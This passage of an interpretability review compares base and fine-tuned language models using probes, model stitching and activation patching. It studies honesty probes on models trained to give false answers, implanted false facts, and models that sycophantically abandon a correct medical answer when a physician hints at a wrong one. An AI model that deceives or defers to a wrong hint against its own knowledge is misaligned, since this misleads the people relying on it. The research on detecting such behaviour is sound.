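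Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint and the honesty signal are largely separate, because their directions had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero. The fingerprint direction separates the two control models, while the honest and dishonest versions come from two other training runs, which may differ in their own way. The honesty direction could therefore be mostly a fingerprint of those runs and still be almost at right angles to the control pair's. Removing the fingerprint direction also made the honesty probe's predictions somewhat worse, and Zolfaghari acknowledges that she can't fully rule out the confound.

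Her tests on new questions don't settle this. In four of the models, the probes transferred almost perfectly to exam questions from another benchmark, MMLU (AUC of at least 0.993). But a probe that detected only a fingerprint would also transfer, because the vectors still come from the same two fine-tuned models.

On paraphrased TruthfulQA questions, by contrast, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five architectures. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction is tied to the wording of the questions. That is hard to reconcile with the MMLU result, since exam questions differ from the training questions far more than paraphrases do. She notes that the LoRA models in the paraphrase test may have had different settings from the main ones, because she had lost the original computing environment. If so, the near-chance scores may be partly due to testing a different pair of models with a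 different fingerprint.

Zolfaghari also tested whether the direction affects what a model writes. She added it to the honest version's residual stream at the layer where the probe did best, at up to twice the average vector length. The results were inconclusive. With 60 answers per setting, no model's error rate rose steadily with the strength. Llama's error rate rose from 53% to 80% when she pushed towards dishonesty, but it also rose to 78% when she pushed equally hard towards honesty. Most of the Llama outputs she inspected had broken down into repeated strings, so the error rates mean little.

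She recommends that any study comparing two fine-tuned versions of a model include a fingerprint control and, where feasible, test the probe on more than one kind of new data. A stricter control would be to train several models per condition and test the probe on models not used to train it. A signal that came only from particular training runs should then disappear.

But even a probe that passed this test would only separate models trained on true answers from models trained on false ones. It would not show whether a model trained on false answers still encodes the true ones, and Zolfaghari makes no such claim. To test that, researchers need vectors from a single fine-tuned model on questions it gets wrong, each labelled with the true answer.

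### Does the true answer survive?

The probes that Mallen and colleagues trained in 2023 usually identified the correct answer on "Bob" prompts, where a probe that only tracked the model's upcoming answer would have failed. But those models still had to answer correctly on "Alice" prompts, so a model may not keep representing the truth if its training never requires correct answers.

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that the correct answer is gone. They gave three instruction-tuned models four-option medical exam questions and changed only the prompt, adding a hint that a person with a certain level of expertise favoured a particular wrong answer. When the person was a "Board-Certified Physician", accuracy dropped from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B.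 The same hint from a first-year medical student had much less effect.

Joswin and colleagues trained probes on runs without a hint to predict the correct letter from the residual stream, then applied them to runs with a hint. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after layer 28, but they still worked almost perfectly where the model kept its answer despite the hint. The researchers conclude that the hint erases the correct answer from the model's internal representations.

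An accuracy of 0.05 is much too low to show that the vector has lost all information about the answer. Without that information, a probe could only guess, which would give an accuracy of about 0.25 with four letters. To score 0.05, the probe must be systematically choosing a wrong letter. Joswin and colleagues' explanation is that the residual stream now encodes the hinted letter where the probe had learned to find the correct one.

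A simpler description is that the probe tracks the answer the model is about to give. The model answers every question in this test correctly without a hint, so in those runs the correct letter is also the letter it is about to output. A high score there can't show which one the probe tracks. With a hint, the two letters differ only when the model follows it, and the probe fails in exactly those cases. The correct letter could still be represented along another direction, which the probe could score well without learning.

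The obvious check is to refit the probe on runs with a hint and test whether it predicts the correct letter on new questions. Joswin and colleagues report no such refit. They trained their non-linear probe on the same runs without hints as the linear one, so its training did no more to make it separate the correct letter from the coming answer. Its failure therefore doesn't rule out that the information merely moved, though they argue that it does. A refit would need a stricter baseline than 0.25, because the hint is always wrong and a probe could reach one in three just by ruling out the hinted letter.

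Other results in the same study are also evidence against erasure. For each question, the researchers subtracted the last-position vector of the run without a hint from that of the run with the physician's hint, then added the difference to the run without a hint at the same layer. This reproduces the hinted run's vector at that position, but it switched only 63% to 82% of answers to the hinted letter. For the remaining questions, the hint's effect must also depend on information elsewhere, probably at earlier positions in the prompt, and these might still contain the correct answer.

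When asked to reason in writing about a diabetic patient, Gemma gave the same correct explanation of the physiology with and without the hint. With the hint, it then picked an option that contradicted its own explanation. This is one hand-picked example, but the model had not lost the medical knowledge.

The same problem arises with fine-tuned models. Suppose a truth probe fitted on the base model scores well below chance on an implanted false fact. The fine-tuned model may now represent the falsehood as true, or the probe may always have tracked the answer the model was about to give rather than the truth. Refitting the probe on the fine-tuned model helps distinguish these explanations only if the probe's training examples include questions on which the truth and the model's answer differ.

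### Using a base model's probe on a later model

A probe trained on the base model could fail on its fine-tuned version just because the format of the residual stream has changed, as a borrowed tuned lens could. Tsatsos applied his probes for unsafe requests, without refitting them, to an instruction-tuned chat version and a distilled version of each base model. The developers of the distilled version had fine-tuned it on about 800,000 samples produced with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

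The AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, although the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. A fixed probe can tolerate this rotation because its score $w \cdot x + b$ depends only on the component of $x$ along $w$, so changes at right angles to $w$ don't affect it.

Even a rotation that does affect the score costs less than one might expect. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle $\theta$ keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them. In terms of AUC, with $\Phi$ as the standard normal distribution function, this means

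$$\text{AUC}_{\text{old}} = \Phi\big(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{new}})\big),$$

where "new" is a probe trained on the later model itself. For the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, a new probe had an AUC of 0.930 and the rotation was 35.1°, so the formula predicts 0.886 for the old probe. It actually reached 0.897. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the angles alone would predict.

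In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that a base model's probe for truth still worked after post-training. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with two later versions, one with supervised fine-tuning only and one with full post-training. On six sets of simple true and false statements, the base model's probe classified the fully post-trained model's vectors about as accurately as that model's own probe, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points.

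Adding the base model's truth direction to a post-trained model's residual stream switched its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding the post-trained model's own truth direction. This is better evidence than probe accuracy alone that the post-trained model uses the base model's direction. But ordinary post-training isn't meant to make a model wrong about cities or chemical symbols, so the result provides little evidence about models that researchers have deliberately trained on false answers.

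For refusals, Du and colleagues found much less carry-over. The fully trained Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the residual stream reduced this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. The separation wasn't complete, however, because adding the base direction to the model with supervised fine-tuning only raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 85%.

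Tsatsos and Du et al. used nearly the same kind of vector, the average state on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Tsatsos found a moderate rotation, while Du et al. found very low similarity between the base model's vector and those of its later versions. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt, whereas Du et al. chose the position and layer where the vector changed refusals most. These differences in position and layer may explain part of the contrast. The results are also compatible if post-training largely preserves the information that a request is harmful but changes how the model turns it into a refusal, which neither study tests directly.

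### Traces on unrelated text

When the training data cover a narrow subject, the LoRA fingerprint in the difference between the two models can reveal what that subject was. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts through synthetic document fine-tuning, some had learned to give risky financial advice or other bad advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

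The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the training. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two residual vectors at each of the first five token positions:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\big).$$

To interpret $\bar\delta_j$, the researchers inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model output the word that a vector represents. At the best position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were related to the training subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, "Culinary" came first. Adding $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's residual stream while it answered unrelated requests made its answers resemble the training documents. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the training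 in 91% of the models. Without them, it did so in 39%, even after trying 50 prompts on the model before and after fine-tuning.

Narrow fine-tuning changes the middle layers, and models trained on false documents are among the clearest cases. Even when such a model shows a late-layer override, its middle layers have changed too. But the trace this leaves is the same whatever the text is about, so it can't by itself represent the answer to a particular question.

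Minder and colleagues think this permanent push towards the training topic is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a permanent push towards baking makes all of them easier to predict. When the researchers reset the fine-tuned model's residual vectors to the original values along this direction, predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two.

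They also found that mixing ordinary web text into the training data could remove most of the trace. Even one web text for every ten training documents reduced it considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B, the added text also weakened the false facts that the training was meant to implant. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the false facts weakened much less as the trace shrank, which suggests that the trace and the implanted fact are largely separate changes.

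Conversely, fine-tuning can change a model a lot without leaving a trace. Broad chat training turns a text predictor into an assistant, yet it left few or no traces that this method could detect. The training data are varied, so their effects don't add up to one constant vector.

### Why similarity and weight change do not locate function

The quickest way to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version is to plot how much each layer changed. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this for Mistral-7B and for OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of its measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes each model's representations of the same inputs at a given layer, calculates how similar every pair is, and then compares the two models' sets of similarities.

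In the largest model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the end. The average residual vector moved by less than 1 unit over most of the layers and by more than 12 at the last one. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-13B on another task, the weight changes were also larger at the end, about twice as large in the final layer as in the early ones.

It is tempting to read these curves as a map of where fine-tuning did its work, but they can't support that. One reason is that differences accumulate. In the notation used earlier, the difference between the two models' residual vectors at layer $\ell$ is

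$$h_\ell^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_\ell^{\text{base}} = (h_0^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_0^{\text{base}}) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(u_k^{\text{fine-tuned}} - u_k^{\text{base}}\big).$$

If every layer adds a small difference in a similar direction, the total difference grows with depth even though no layer matters more than the others. A late layer's own contribution may also differ only because its input does.

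Another reason is that similarity scores don't measure how a difference affects the output. Suppose a residual vector has length 100 and training adds a component of length 5 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.9988, but if the added component points from one answer towards another, it may change the output. A component of length 50 would lower the cosine to 0.894, but if the remaining layers and the unembedding don't respond to its direction, the output stays the same. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found similarities of at least 0.9998 between base models and versions trained only with reinforcement learning. He reasonably left those models out of a study about surviving large changes, but the figure doesn't measure how much their answers had changed.

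The scores also depend on technical choices. Residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values, which can dominate a cosine similarity. Tsatsos compared the safe-to-unsafe directions of one base model and its later versions without rescaling the coordinates. The cosine varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he held out, and he chose not to interpret those numbers.

The size of a weight change has a similar limitation. If training changes a matrix $W$ by $\Delta W$, the output for an input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$. A large $\Delta W$ has no effect on inputs for which this product is zero, while a small one can have a large effect if it acts on a direction in which the activations are large.

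The other experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that a large change to a model's layers can have little effect. In one, they swapped the last fifth of the layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-13B. These layers differ most between the two versions, but MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.002.

Researchers trained LoRA additions on different fifths of the model's layers, keeping the number of trained parameters nearly constant. On school mathematics problems, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% with only the second fifth from the input trained, against 28% with all layers trained. OLMo2-1B scored 13.5% with only the last fifth trained, against 19% with all layers trained. So the layers that change most in ordinary fine-tuning aren't necessarily the best ones to train. This doesn't prove that ordinary fine-tuning works through the middle layers, since restricting which layers are trained may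 lead to a different solution.

Two sets of weight changes can shift behaviour in the same direction with almost no weights in common. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited five instruction-tuned models to make them less likely to lie when told to. They measured which inputs to each weight matrix were more active when the model was prompted for false answers than for true ones. They scored each weight by combining this measurement with the weight's size, then rescaled the top-scoring 4% of weights in every attention and MLP matrix. On a benchmark of instructions to deceive, the average share of honest answers rose from 63.0% to 84.9%.

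An older selection rule raised it to 76.6%, although the two rules chose almost entirely different weights, with an overlap of at most 4% of all the weights that either selected. Many of the weights in the main edit were close to zero, and leaving those unchanged gave the same result. Because the method edits the same share of every matrix, a plot of the number of edited weights by layer would be flat whichever layers produced the effect.

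The study of hints by Joswin and colleagues also found a pattern that stood out in a comparison but had little effect on answers. When the researchers averaged the effect of a hint over many questions, most of the vectors for different levels of expertise pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines above 0.93 between neighbouring levels below the physician. Adding the physician's average vector to runs without a hint switched at most 7% of answers, no more than a random vector did, even though such an average resembled a general "trust the expert" direction. Only the vectors specific to each question had a large effect.

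## Joining one model's early layers to another model's late layers

Researchers can test whether a late-layer change is self-contained by feeding the output of the base model's early layers into the fine-tuned model's late layers. Joining parts of two models like this is called model stitching. It is possible here because a base model and its fine-tuned version normally have the same architecture.

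Stitching is harder when neither model was fine-tuned from the other, because their residual streams encode information in different formats. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) joins models of different sizes by training an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) to translate between them. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that a map trained only to produce the right outputs can make the models look more similar than they are, since it may rely on quirks of the later layers. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and usually keeps the base model's format well enough that no map is needed.

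### An earlier experiment with single attention heads

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) reported one of the first studies to move internal activations from a fine-tuned language model into its base. They studied an ability that fine-tuning had improved. They gave models short texts that place seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ...") and asked what one box contained. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one without, were right 82% of the time.

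The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that are mostly responsible for retrieving the right object. Some detect the object's position in the text, others pass that position to the last token, and a final group uses it to fetch the object. When the outputs of all other heads were replaced by their averages, Llama still reached its full accuracy of 66%. In the same test, these 72 heads gave the arithmetic models 73% and 72%, while random sets of heads gave about zero. A new search in the arithmetic models found sets of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72.

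To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama and an arithmetic model on the same text. They then replaced the outputs of chosen heads in Llama with those of the same heads in the arithmetic model. Replacing only the fetching heads raised Llama to the arithmetic model's accuracy. Replacing the heads that pass on the position also helped a lot. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism the base model already used.

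That conclusion is well supported for this one task, but it doesn't show that the improvement lies in the fetching heads. They come at the end of the chain, and the arithmetic model computed their outputs from its own residual stream, so the copied outputs include any improvement made by earlier layers. The fetching heads may have improved, or they may just have received better input. To separate these possibilities, one would have to run the arithmetic model's fetching heads on Llama's own residual stream.

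### The four-cell test

Zhou makes that kind of comparison for the whole late stack. He sets the boundary about 60% of the way through the layers, at layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Let $U_B$ and $U_D$ be the upstream states that the base model and its fine-tuned descendant produce at this boundary, and let $L_B$ and $L_D$ be their late stacks.

To choose which tokens to compare, he gives both models the same prompt and lets each write its most probable token at every step until they disagree. Up to that point, the text is identical. The descendant's token at the disagreement is $t^+$ and the base model's is $t^-$. The margin for the fine-tuned model's answer, with upstream state $U$ and late stack $L$, is then

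$$Y(U, L) = \text{logit}_{U,L}(t^+) - \text{logit}_{U,L}(t^-).$$

There are four combinations of upstream state and late stack, two of which are the original models and two of which are hybrids. From them, Zhou calculates the effect of replacing the base late stack with the fine-tuned one, once on each upstream state:

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B)$$

$$\Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B).$$

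The difference between the two effects is the interaction:

$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B.$$

If $C$ is near zero, the fine-tuned late layers have about the same effect whichever model's early layers feed them. If $C$ is positive, they have more effect when the fine-tuned model's own early layers feed them.

The hybrids are a fair test only if nothing from the wrong model's early layers reaches the late layers. Zhou therefore replaces the residual vectors at every position in the text and has the late layers recompute their attention from the new vectors. In the main analysis, all four combinations use the fine-tuned model's final normalisation and unembedding, so differences between them can't come from the final conversion into scores.

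Zhou uses these quantities to distinguish late expression from late self-containment. A change has late expression if $\Delta_D$ is large, meaning the late layers bring out the new answer inside the fine-tuned model. Late self-containment requires $\Delta_B$ to be about as large as $\Delta_D$.

The definition of $C$ is symmetric, which affects how we should read it. Rearranging the terms gives

$$C = \big[Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_D)\big] - \big[Y(U_D, L_B) - Y(U_B, L_B)\big],$$

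which is how much more the fine-tuned upstream state helps the fine-tuned late stack than it helps the base one. So a positive $C$ tells us that the early and late changes achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. It doesn't tell us that one of them is the real change and the other merely supports it.

### Three mechanisms with the same lens curve

An invented example shows what the test adds to a logit lens. Suppose a base model answers "cheetah" to a question and its fine-tuned version answers "tiger". In both models, the lens gives "tiger" a margin of −4 at the boundary. The margin then falls to −5 in the base model's late layers but rises to +3 in the fine-tuned model's. At least three mechanisms could produce this difference.

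- **A fixed late bias.** The late layers have learned to add 8 logits in favour of "tiger", whatever the early layers pass to them.
- **A late reader of an early flag.** The early layers have learned to mark the question as belonging to the training topic, in a direction that the unembedding ignores. The late layers have learned to add the 8 logits only if they find this mark.
- **An early change invisible to the lens.** The early layers have learned to write information about tigers in a direction that the unembedding ignores. The late layers haven't changed, but even in the base model they convert such information into support for "tiger".

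The four combinations give these margins:

| Mechanism | $Y(U_B, L_B)$ | $Y(U_B, L_D)$ | $Y(U_D, L_B)$ | $Y(U_D, L_D)$ | $\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_D$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed late bias | −5 | +3 | −5 | +3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Late reader of an early flag | −5 | −5 | −5 | +3 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Early change invisible to the lens | −5 | −5 | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lens would show the same override in all three cases. Subtracting the base model's curve wouldn't distinguish them either, because in each case the two models have the same margin at the boundary and differ by 8 logits at the end. Yet in the early-change case, the late weights could be identical to the base model's, so calling the change a late patch would be wrong.

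The interaction $C$ is 0 for both the fixed late bias and the early change, so it can't distinguish them on its own. The late effects can, since $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_D$ are both 8 for the fixed late bias and both 0 for the early change. A near-zero interaction alone therefore doesn't show that a change is self-contained in the late layers.

$C$ can also be negative. If the early change and the late change were each enough to produce "tiger", the four margins might be −5, +3, +3 and +3. $\Delta_B$ would then be 8, $\Delta_D$ would be 0 and $C$ would be −8. The late stack would contribute nothing inside the fine-tuned model, but only because the early change already raises the margin to +3.

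### Results for released models

Among the released models, the mathematics-trained OpenMath2 comes closest to having a fixed late bias. On mathematics prompts, its late layers had a large effect that was nearly the same on the base model's state (3.43 logits) as on its own (3.28 logits), so it shows late self-containment. The interaction was −0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.45 to +0.13. Instruction-following descendants of the same base model had an average interaction of +1.67 on the same kind of prompt, so the subject of the prompts doesn't explain the difference.

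"Bias" would be a misleading word for what OpenMath2 learned, because its late layers favour different tokens on different prompts. To find the right token, they must use information from the earlier layers, and the base model's earlier layers apparently supply enough of it. Zhou suggests that the training mainly improved how the late layers read out mathematical work that the base model already does. That would make OpenMath2 a fairly good example of a readout change.

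Zhou then compared seven released descendants of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts, covering facts, reasoning, formatting, conversation and safety. The interaction ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to +2.20 for the final version of Tulu 3, an openly documented assistant. It was also clearly positive for Meta's own instruction-tuned model, the Hermes-3 assistant and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All seven share a base model, so neither architecture nor starting weights can explain the spread. But their developers used different data, methods and amounts of training, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

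Further training doesn't automatically produce a positive interaction. Zhou trained two LoRA versions of the base model on running text, one on code and one on biomedical articles. Both got nearly 5% better at predicting text from their subject, but their interactions on the 1,400 prompts were −0.002 and +0.018. These near-zero values are weak evidence, because the prompts were mostly unrelated to the training text and the training may have had little effect on them. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction rose to +0.28.

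Zhou measured Tulu 3 checkpoints from successive training stages on the tokens where the base and final models disagree. The interaction was +0.42 after supervised fine-tuning, +1.22 after a stage that trains the model to prefer the better of two responses, and +1.46 at the end. OLMo-2, which also has published checkpoints from each stage, showed a similar rise. Some increase is expected when the test tokens are selected using the final model's choices. But the Tulu values were almost as far apart (+0.40, +1.15 and +1.32) when Zhou instead selected tokens where the base model disagreed with the first-stage checkpoint.

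### How much of an instruction-tuned change is late?

The broadest result covers five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 prompts about conversation, formatting and safety. The interaction was positive in every pair, ranging from +1.25 in Llama to +2.53 in Mistral and averaging +1.68. This average is the difference between the two late effects given earlier, 2.44 logits on the tuned model's own state and 0.76 on the base state.

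The total difference between the original models at these tokens was 4.99 logits. It can be split into three parts:

$$Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B) = \Delta_B + \big[Y(U_D, L_B) - Y(U_B, L_B)\big] + C.$$

The term in square brackets is what the fine-tuned upstream state achieves with the base model's late stack. Subtracting the other terms from the total gives 2.55, so the split is

$$4.99 = 0.76 + 2.55 + 1.68.$$

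About half of the shift appears when only the early and middle layers come from the fine-tuned model and the late layers come from the original. About 15% appears when only the late layers come from the fine-tuned model. The remaining third or so appears only when both come from the fine-tuned model. On average, then, the largest part of the shift resembles the early change in the invented example.

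A margin can change without changing the output, so Zhou also checked which token ranked first. Inserting the fine-tuned late stack changed the top token nearly as often on the base state (49% of cases) as on the fine-tuned state (53%). But the new top token was the one the instruction-tuned model would have written in only 22% of cases on the base state, compared with 51% on the fine-tuned state.

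One of Zhou's less prominent checks may be the most relevant to disputes about overrides. He restricted the analysis to cases in which the instruction-tuned model's own boundary state, passed directly through the unembedding, did not yet favour the model's final token. A logit lens would show these cases as late decisions. The interaction was still positive, so the late layers depended on a changed upstream state that the lens did not reveal.

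The results also vary with the prompts. On a set consisting mostly of exam questions and school mathematics, the fine-tuned late stack on the base state moved the margin by −1.18 logits, away from the fine-tuned model's token. The interaction was +1.81, so the same late stack moved the margin by about +0.6 on the fine-tuned model's upstream state. This set included 5,889 disagreements from five model families, and its prompts are closer than conversation and formatting prompts to the factual questions in many reports of overrides. At least in these models, whether the fine-tuned late layers favored the new answer depended on the upstream state they received.

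### The same responses with familiar or invented cues

Released models differ in too many ways to show what makes a late change depend on earlier layers. Zhou therefore trained pairs of LoRA models that differed only in how the output format was requested. Every training problem came with a request for one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or the answer in reverse. One model in each pair received the request as an ordinary instruction, and the other received it as an invented code, such as "::DAX::", that always stood for the same format. Both models trained on the same problems and target responses for the same number of steps.

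He trained three pairs of models with different random seeds from each of two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,928 examples per model. The test used the first token of each response to 117 new problems in all four formats. The table gives $C$ for the model with invented codes minus $C$ for the model with ordinary instructions.

| Base model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average | 95% interval |
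|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +3.05 | +9.50 | +4.13 | +5.56 | +3.07 to +9.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.09 | +3.72 | +6.73 | +4.18 | +2.11 to +6.70 |

All six differences are positive, but within each base model the largest is about three times the smallest. With three seeds per base model, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

A plausible explanation is that the base model's early layers already represent "answer in JSON" as a request for JSON, and the late layers can use that representation. Those early layers have never learned what "::DAX::" means. The late layers could have learned to interpret the code without help, since its tokens are still present in the base model's residual stream, but training seems to have led the early layers to do at least part of the interpretation.

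The invented codes raised the interaction, $C$, but did not always make it positive. In two of the three Llama models trained on the codes, $C$ was still negative, meaning that the fine-tuned late stack had a larger effect on the base state than on its own state. $C$ was lower still in their partners trained on ordinary instructions.

The choice of competing token also affects the result. When Zhou measured only the target token's logit, the average difference was +4.13 for Llama, almost the same as before, but fell to +2.15 for Qwen. More than half of the Qwen effect therefore came from the competing token's logit.

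These differences were not visible in the models' behaviour, as every model used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time on new problems. The overall size of the LoRA changes was also similar within each base model, at 9.2 to 9.7 for Qwen and 10.7 to 10.8 for Llama. Two models can therefore learn the same responses through weight changes of about the same size, even when their early and late layers contribute differently to those responses.

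### Do the hybrids distort the result?

Each hybrid pairs early and late layers that don't run together in normal use. If the fine-tuned late layers fail on the base state because it differs from their usual input, $\Delta_B$ will be too small and the interaction too large. We might then mistake a technical mismatch for a learned dependence.

The two models' layers may be mismatched because training rotated the residual stream, so that the same information is encoded in a slightly different direction. Zhou estimated the best overall rotation between the models on half of the prompts, corrected for it, and tested the correction on the other half. The average interaction barely changed, from +1.609 to +1.615. This rules out a single rotation of the whole space, but the correction can't repair a mismatch that affects only some directions or some prompts.

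Zhou also moved gradually from the base state to the fine-tuned state, and the effect grew smoothly. If the hybrids were simply broken, one might expect a sudden jump. However, when he scrambled the difference between the two states but kept its size, the interaction was still 31% as large as the real one. So a disturbance without the right content can produce some interaction, but most of it seems to depend on what the fine-tuned state contains.

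The five-pair averages give another reason to doubt a complete breakdown. If both hybrids had lost all ability to tell the two tokens apart, their margins would be near zero and would differ from the base model's margin by about the same amount. But inserting the fine-tuned late stack moved the base margin by 0.76 logits, while inserting the fine-tuned upstream state moved it by 2.55. Partial damage is still possible, especially since the smaller effect is the one that damage would reduce.

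The choice of boundary seems to matter less. The interaction was positive at every boundary Zhou tried, from 40% of the way through the layers to just before the last one. In four of the model pairs, replacing only the last three layers kept 52% of the interaction, and replacing only the last layer kept 23%. Even the last layer therefore has more effect when it receives input from the fine-tuned model's earlier layers. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a study of speech models, avoids choosing a single boundary by building both hybrids at every one.

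The choice of tokens is a more serious limit. The test uses places where the two models disagree, so by construction each model prefers its own token there. The interaction was smaller at later disagreements chosen at random, and it fell to 3% of the original when Zhou scored the same pair of tokens at an earlier point in the text, before the models disagreed. That drop is somewhat reassuring, because a general fault in the hybrids should have shown up there too. But it also means that the averages describe selected moments rather than the typical token a model writes. Zhou didn't let the hybrids write whole responses, so we don't know how they would behave over a longer text.

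All of these results come from a single-author preprint and cover only dense models, in which every token uses all the weights. Many large models instead send each token through a few of many specialised blocks, and swapping layers between such models would need additional controls. Laubrock's early-layer result for authorship judgments, which also came from layer-swapped hybrids, provides some related evidence.

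None of the models in Zhou's tests had been trained to replace a true answer with a false one, which is the case most discussions of overrides are about. The test would be easy to apply to such a model. For the question about the fastest animal, Churina and colleagues could take the earlier copy's internal state at about layer 26 and run the later copy's remaining layers on it. If the output was still "tiger", the later copy's late layers would be enough to cause the collapse of "cheetah". If the output was "cheetah", the collapse would also depend on changes that training had made before layer 26, where the lens still showed the true answer ahead.

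## Copying internal states at chosen positions in the prompt

Model stitching replaces the residual vectors at every position in the text at once. It can therefore show which layers matter, but not whether a change sits in the model's reading of a passage, in its reading of the question, or only at the last position, where it writes the answer. Activation patching can separate these. Researchers record the residual vectors from one run, the donor, and write some of them into another run, the recipient. For a chosen layer $k$ and a chosen set of positions $S$, the recipient's vectors become

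$$\tilde h_{k,i} = \begin{cases} h^{\text{donor}}_{k,i} & \text{if } i \in S,\\ h^{\text{recipient}}_{k,i} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the recipient's own later layers compute the rest. The donor can be the same model with a different prompt, or a different model with the same prompt. A study of fine-tuning needs two models on the same prompt. If $S$ covers every position, the result is a stitched hybrid.

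A common way to report the effect is as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{share} = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{recipient}}}{Y_{\text{donor}} - Y_{\text{recipient}}},$$

where $Y$ is the quantity of interest, such as a logit margin. A share of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a share of 1 means that it transferred the whole difference. The shares for different positions don't have to add up to 1, since later layers may find the same information in two places or need it from both.

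### Why the last position is not enough

Most lens curves come from the last position, but in the early layers the information that decides the answer is often at an earlier position. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) shows this with sentence pairs such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the model should continue with "linguist". It reports that a patch works at the subject's position in the early layers and at the final position in the late ones.

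The effect of copying a state can change abruptly from one layer to the next. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a chat model with 34 layers, a prompt that asked for the capital of Russia. They replaced the vector at "Russia" with the corresponding vector from the same prompt about Japan. When they did this at layers up to 21, the model answered "Tokyo". From layer 22, it still answered "Moscow", because later positions already contained information about the country.

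Suppose fine-tuning had changed how layer 10 of this model represents "Russia". A lens on the last position might show the base and fine-tuned models matching for 20 layers and diverging only near the end. This pattern would look like a late-layer override, even though the change was in the first third of the network.

### Readable in two places, used in one

A word can also be readable at the last position without the model using it there. Zahedi and colleagues tested this with two-step questions such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas. They read the residual vectors with the logit lens and with a Jacobian lens, which uses the average effect of small changes at a given layer on the model's output. On the 25 US questions the model answered correctly, the Jacobian lens typically found the state at the city's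 position from layer 7. For the Dallas question, "Texas" also appeared at the last position at layer 23, three layers before "Austin".

To find out which copy mattered, the researchers replaced only the part of a vector that pointed towards the old word. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$ be unit vectors for the two words, and let $c = v_{\text{old}} \cdot h$ measure how much of the old word the vector contains. The edited vector is then

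$$h_{\text{edited}} = h + s\,|c|\,v_{\text{new}} - c\,v_{\text{old}},$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the new word. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento". Across 40 pairs of US questions, swaps at the city's position produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, and the equivalent swaps of countries worked 98% of the time. At the last position, the success rate was at most 8% for states and 22% for countries. On the Dallas question, the swap there made the model say "California", so it changed the output without changing the reasoning towards a capital.

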